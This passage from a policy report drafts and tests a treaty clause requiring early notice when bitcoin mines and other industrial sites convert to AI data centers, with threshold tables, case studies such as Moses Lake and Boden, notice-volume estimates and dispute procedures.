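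A ban on mixed sites would also be easy to sidestep. The owner could sell half the site to a subsidiary, put up a fence and ask the utility for a second connection, without moving any machines. If the ban covered other industrial loads, it would also stop a smelter from hosting an AI hall, even though smelting equipment is easy to tell apart from servers.

It seems better to require owners to separate and meter the two uses. An owner could mine and run AI at the same site but not in the same hall. Each AI hall would have its own feeder and a meter fast enough for the method that Kimpson and colleagues describe, and inspectors could enter the mining halls as well. The treaty could also cap the speed of the mining halls' network links, which would hinder hidden AI chips far more than miners.

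The extra cost should be small next to what owners already spend on a conversion, and large operators like IREN build many of their AI halls separately anyway. It would be a bigger burden for someone adding a container or two to an old mine, which is another reason to start the requirement at 1 MW. Below that, owners would still have to declare AI chips but wouldn't have to rewire the site.

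## A sample definition tested on nine cases

The clause below puts the rules suggested so far into treaty language. It was written for this report, and no government or research group has proposed it. It assumes a treaty like the MIRI draft, with a register of AI chips and 14 days' notice of every chip transfer. It adds warning before the chips move, which that draft lacks.

### The clause

1. *Early notice.* Each party keeps a list of industrial sites, working or idle, that can draw 5 MW or more from the grid or from their own generators. The party notifies the treaty body within 14 days after anyone signs either of two documents for a listed site, if the document covers at least 1 MW: an order for cooling or power distribution designed for more than 40 kW in any one rack, or a lease or option that gives a tenant space for AI chips. Nobody may bring AI chips into that space until 90 days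 after the notice. The notice lapses if no AI chips arrive within three years.
2. *Firm notice.* The party notifies the treaty body at least 30 days before the AI chips at any site, listed or not, first exceed 1 MW of power or 1,000 H100-equivalents. Graphics cards and other chips that could run AI count toward the 1,000 but not toward the 1 MW.
3. *Growth notice.* The party notifies the treaty body at least 14 days before AI power at a site passes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 MW, and before each further 50 MW. It does the same before a site's computing capacity passes any limit that the treaty sets elsewhere.
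4. *Exemptions.* No notice is due for:
   - new mining machines that can only compute hashes, or cooling for them, as long as inspectors may test the hashes and the mining machines stay on that cooling loop;
   - AI chips that replace other AI chips in a declared hall without raising its power, and building work for that purpose;
   - repairs, and replacement of worn-out electrical equipment with equipment of the same rating;
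   - customers who rent computing but take no space.
5. *Look-back.* Orders and leases signed for one site within any 12 months count as one. Adjoining land with the same owner or host is one site, however many power connections it has.
6. *Records.* Before making an exempt change of 1 MW or more, the owner writes down why it is exempt, and keeps the record for five years.

The list has to count a site's own generators because some miners barely use the grid. EIA describes a Pennsylvania mine that gets its power directly from the nuclear plant next door, and others beside gas wells, burning methane that the well owners would otherwise flare. Koopmanschap and Barten add that generating power off the grid is a fairly easy way to hide a data center of any size.

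### What each number does

Most of the numbers are compromises, and negotiators could defend others. The table gives the main effect of moving each one.

| Number | If lower | If higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW to be on the list | The list fills with hospitals and cold stores | At 10 MW, sites with room for up to 7,700 H100s drop off |
| 40 kW in any one rack | More mining equipment needs an exemption | More AI racks go in without early notice |
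| 1 MW for an order or lease | Small offices and laboratories have to report | Larger pilot projects start without early notice |
| 90-day wait | Inspectors have less time in the unfinished building | Owners of fast projects hold idle equipment |
| 30 days before the first chips | At 14 days, it adds nothing to the transfer notice | Owners of air-cooled halls lose money on idle chips |
| 1 MW or 1,000 H100-equivalents | More notices from universities and small companies | More computing runs before inspectors have seen the site |
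| Doubling of AI power, or 50 MW | More notices from each site | Larger expansions between notices |
| 12-month look-back | Owners can split orders more easily | Owners must keep track of orders for longer |
| Five years of records | An owner can discard the file while the equipment is still running | More paperwork, including after a sale |

The 14 days for filing an early notice give the company time to tell its government and the government time to tell the treaty body. The three-year lapse keeps abandoned projects from piling up on the list.

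The 1,000-chip limit is the hardest to justify. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters would take to reach the training limits, assuming that the chips run at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10²² operations, where monitoring starts, in under three hours, and 10²⁴, where the ban starts, in about 12 days. A cluster of 100 would take 117 days to reach the ban level, and a cluster of 10,000 would take just over a day.

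The MIRI register can be 90 days out of date, and by the same arithmetic, about 130 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in that time. A limit meant only to stop anyone from finishing a banned training run between two register updates should therefore be 130 chips, or about 0.17 MW. The limit of 1,000 is defensible only if the 14-day transfer notices work, since they would reveal smaller deliveries. Inspectors with little faith in chip tracking should want a limit closer to 130.

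Lowering the power threshold for the list of sites quickly brings in many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, not counting factories. At 1 MW, a data center's steady load looks much like that of a large hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse. At 5 MW the list would still be long, but each entry could be a single line with a name, an address and a maximum power, and nobody would inspect a site merely because it was listed.

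The firm notice's 30 days matter mainly where there was no early notice, such as for an air-cooled hall at a site too small for the list. Thirty days gives inspectors time to visit and install cameras. Ninety days would give them more time, but chips lose value while they sit unused. If 1,000 H100s cost $31 million and lose their value evenly over four years, they lose about $21,000 a day, so another 60 days would cost their owner about $1.3 million. Owners could avoid much of that loss by asking for later delivery.

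The look-back period applies only to orders and leases, because the firm and growth notices are based on all AI chips at the site, whenever they arrived. An owner could order 0.9 MW of dense cooling every 13 months and never have to give an early notice. However, filling a 100 MW mine that way would take about 120 years, and the firm notice would be due with the second batch of chips. Extending the period to five years, as in American air-pollution law, would close a very small gap, but every buyer of a mine would have to find the previous owner's orders.

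All these numbers will become outdated, so they belong in an annex that the treaty body can revise. The MIRI draft has a procedure for this. The head of its technical body can immediately change the size threshold for a covered cluster if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it.

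### Nine cases under four rules

Three simpler rules serve as comparisons. None has exemptions or a look-back period.

- Chips only: 14 days' notice before any single delivery of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents.
- Works only: notice when anyone orders at least 1 MW of cooling or power distribution designed for more than 40 kW in one rack.
- Share only: 14 days' notice before AI passes 5 percent of the site's contracted power.

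Moses Lake and Boden are real projects, and the other seven cases are invented. "Late" means that inspectors learn of a conversion only about two weeks before the chips arrive, when the building is probably finished.

| Case | Is early warning needed? | Chips only | Works only | Share only | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100 MW mine replaces its ASICs with newer ones | No | None | None | None | None |
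| A miner installs 20 MW of liquid cooling for dense mining cabinets | No | None | False alarm | None | None, but a record |
| An 18 MW AI hall replaces 13,800 H100s with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs on the same power | No | False alarm | False alarm | None | None, but a record |
| Moses Lake: an 18 MW mine gives way to an AI data center | Yes | Late | Notice | Late | Notice |
| Boden: 2,000 GPUs at a 32 MW mine, then 10,000 | Yes | Late | Notice | Late, then missed | Notice |
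| A new cloud customer rents half of an existing AI hall | No | None | None | None | None |
| The owner of an empty 20 MW factory lets it to a tenant that installs 10 MW of air-cooled H100s | Yes | Late | Missed | Late | Notice |
| A 100 MW mine adds three 130 kW AI racks every quarter for a year | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Notice |
| A 10 MW AI hall goes back to mining | No | None | None | None | None, but a register update |

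The chips-only rule gives five wrong results, and the other two simple rules give four each. The sample clause gives none, but that is weak evidence in its favor because it was drafted with cases like these in mind.

At Moses Lake, the equipment order would have triggered the early notice. Bitfarms, as Keel was then called, announced that the site would support up to 190 kW per rack, almost five times the clause's limit. The Energy Mag's *Bitfarms Plans to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining by 2027* (2025) dates the announcement to November 13, 2025, so the notice would have been due no later than November 27. The 90-day wait would have ended by February 25, 2026, two months before the company switched off its mining machines.

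That notice would also have come before the plan to demolish the mine became widely known. *Bitfarms Files to Convert Cryptomine into AI Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported the plan on January 27. A lease could not have triggered notice, because the company originally intended to rent out GPUs itself and had no tenant.

At Boden, HIVE would have had to give early notice when it ordered liquid cooling for the first 2,000 GPUs, assuming racks above 40 kW. At 1.8 kW per chip, the first installation would draw 3.6 MW and the expanded one 18 MW. HIVE would therefore have had to give firm notice at the start and growth notices at 4, 8 and 16 MW, which it could have combined into one.

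The quarterly additions show why the clause has two limits on chips. Each delivery of three racks adds about 550 H100-equivalents but only 0.39 MW. The second delivery takes the site past 1,000 H100-equivalents, so the owner must give firm notice before it arrives, although the site is still using less than 0.8 MW for AI. The look-back rule requires early notice with the third order, when the year's total reaches 1.17 MW.

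The AI hall that returns to mining would still have liquid cooling, backup power and a fast network, so the owner could bring AI chips back without new building work or a lease. The register would show 7,700 H100s leaving. If AI power later rose back above 1 MW, the firm notice would apply again, but inspectors would have only 30 days' warning. They could reasonably ask to keep cameras in the hall for as long as the cooling, power and network equipment remains.

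### What the wrong results cost

False alarms are the less harmful error. The miner with new liquid cooling would lose some time and perhaps receive an unnecessary visit. The owner of the 18 MW AI hall would have more at stake because new chips could not be used until the notice period ended. An owner who gave notice early would lose nothing, but one who forgot would have 10,000 GPUs idle for two weeks. At the $45 million a year that HIVE reportedly hoped to charge for hosting that many, the delay would cost the host about $1.7 million.

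The greater harm from false alarms is that the treaty body might stop reading notices carefully. If a tenth of American mines installed liquid cooling for ASICs in a given year and a tenth started converting to AI, a rule based on works alone would produce as many false alarms as real warnings.

At Moses Lake, chips-only notice would have come after inspectors had lost their chance to look behind the walls. The company originally expected to finish in December 2026, so the notice would have arrived about a year after the equipment order. If the work ended in December 2027, the later date in the state's record, the gap would be about two years.

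Missed conversions are the most serious errors because a site can do a lot of computing without being visited. The figures below are worst cases, since declared chips would still be monitored. The quarterly additions would leave the mine with about 2,200 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over five days. The tenant in the empty factory would have 7,700 H100s and need a day and a half to do the same. At Boden, a share-only rule misses growth of about 20,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 14 hours.

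### How the clause itself could fail

A miner who installs 0.9 MW of air-cooled servers doesn't have to give notice. That is enough power for about 690 H100s, which would reach 10²⁴ operations in 17 days. The owner of a factory with a 4 MW connection isn't on the list and would have to give only the firm notice. Chip tracking is the remedy in both cases, and lowering the limits would mostly add notices from people who aren't hiding anything.

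An owner could also claim the mining exemption for cooling that was always meant for AI chips. The clause makes notice due as soon as the mining machines leave the cooling loop, but an owner might not report this. If inspectors tested the hashes only once a year, the removal could go undetected for up to a year.

There will be false alarms too, when companies order equipment for projects that they never finish, but those notices will lapse.

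A government determined to hide a conversion wouldn't send the notice. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state is actively concealing. Under the clause, such a site would be in breach from the day its owner ordered the cooling, but someone would still have to find it.

### How many notices to expect

The only available list is EIA's, which had 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites as of early 2024. EIA had both the location and the capacity of only 52 of them, in 21 states, and it warned that mining companies often move in search of cheaper electricity. According to Earthjustice's *U.S. Energy Information Administration to Advance New Survey*, EIA announced plans for a second survey later in 2024, but in April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described better tracking of these sites as an option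 for the federal government.

No source gives the share of mines that convert or refit each year, so the rates below are assumptions. They are:

- All 137 sites still operate, have at least 5 MW and are as large as the average mine in EIA's count, 102 MW.
- About 5 percent of them start a conversion each year in the low estimate, 10 percent in the middle one and 20 percent in the high one.
- One more project is abandoned after its early notice for every three that go ahead.
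- Each converted site eventually gives all its power to AI and so passes six growth steps, from 2 to 64 MW. In the low estimate, owners combine the steps into two notices, about one for each 50 MW building.

| Notices a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notices, projects that go ahead | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| Early notices, abandoned projects | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Firm notices | 7 | 14 | 28 |
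| Growth notices | 14 | 84 | 168 |
| Total | 30 | 117 | 233 |

The middle estimate is about one notice every three days. Most of these are growth notices, which are also the easiest to reduce. If notice were due at each fourfold increase instead of each doubling, with growth between notices still limited to 50 MW, a site would pass three steps instead of six and the middle total would fall to 75. But a site could then grow from 16 MW to almost 64 MW without a notice.

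The estimate is probably too high for growth notices, because a few mines of up to 500 MW raise the average and a smaller site passes fewer steps. It may be too low for early notices if miners are leaving the business as fast as recent announcements suggest. It also excludes smelters, paper mills and every other factory on the list, as well as the firm notices owed by new AI data centers.

The exemptions reduce the number of notices. If each mine replaces its ASICs every four years, about 34 of the 137 would do so in any year. A rule covering every change of processor would require a notice for each replacement, whereas the clause requires owners only to record it in their own files.

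### Who settles a doubtful case

Some changes will be hard to classify. A miner might order immersion tanks before deciding what to put in them, or a tenant might describe its servers as ordinary cloud machines. The owner should be able to ask its own government for a ruling before signing anything, as owners can under American air-pollution law and English planning law. Governments' rulings could diverge, as regional definitions on the American grid can, so each government would send its rulings to the treaty body, which would publish them without company names.

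An owner who didn't want to wait could file a provisional notice. The 90 days would start at once, and the owner could withdraw the notice if the government ruled that the change was exempt. This makes reporting a doubtful change easier than arguing about it.

The harder disputes are between governments. Scher and colleagues lay out a procedure modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that suspects another must notify it, and the other has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the chemical treaty. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can ask the technical body for documents, hold closed technical sessions, or order a *challenge inspection*, a visit to a suspected site on short notice. The inspected country must then open the site within 24 hours.

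Five days is quick for diplomats, but in that time a site that already has 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations four times over. Early notice lets governments have the same argument before any chips are installed.

The weak point is the Council, which decides by consensus and must approve any challenge inspection. The United States and China could therefore each block the inspection of a mine on their own territory. Each country could also receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, about the number of early notices in the middle estimate for American mines alone, so these inspections can't be the ordinary way of checking conversions. An early notice would instead have to lead automatically to a routine visit, without a vote. It would be better for the technical body to decide whether a given change needs notice, and for its decision to stand unless the Council overturned it. Since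 a single Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, the treaty would also need to bar members from voting on their own sites, which the two governments might well refuse.

### What follows from a late notice

Many late notices will come from companies that misread the rule. The simplest penalty is the wait itself, because the 90 days run from the date of the notice, not the order, and nobody has to prove intent. But the wait would delay only owners who file very late. If Keel had not filed until it stopped mining in April 2026, its wait would have ended in July, long before it could use any chips. If Hyperscale Data had filed for its Michigan site on November 1, it could not have brought in chips until January 30, which would have delayed the first 10 MW by one or two months. For slower projects, national law would need to add a fine.

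Once chips are running, inspectors need to know whether the site could already have broken the training limits. A rough test is to multiply the number of H100-equivalents by the number of days they ran before the notice. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a banned run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 11,700 H100-days. Chips running at full speed would need half that, so a cautious limit is about 5,800. A site with 1,200 chips that reported four days late would have accumulated 4,800 H100-days, and the treaty body could treat the delay as a paperwork failure. A site with 15,000 chips would pass the limit in under ten hours.

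Above the limit, the chips should stay off until inspectors have checked the logs and power records. The MIRI draft requires AI hardware to stay off wherever inspectors can't otherwise be sure that it isn't doing prohibited work. The test covers only the chips that the owner declares, so it is useful for catching honest mistakes but much less useful for detecting concealment.

The Executive Council would handle cases where a government repeatedly sent notices late, or held back notices that companies had filed on time. The draft lets the Council demand extra monitoring, require a country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The Council can also recommend *protective actions*, which range from seizing chips to cyberattacks and military strikes. Countries may take these actions against activities that aim to develop superintelligence and breach certain articles, including the one on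 registers and transfers. If drafters put the site notice rule in that article, a government might cite a missed notice as part of its case for an attack, so the clause should state that a late notice alone never justifies protective actions.
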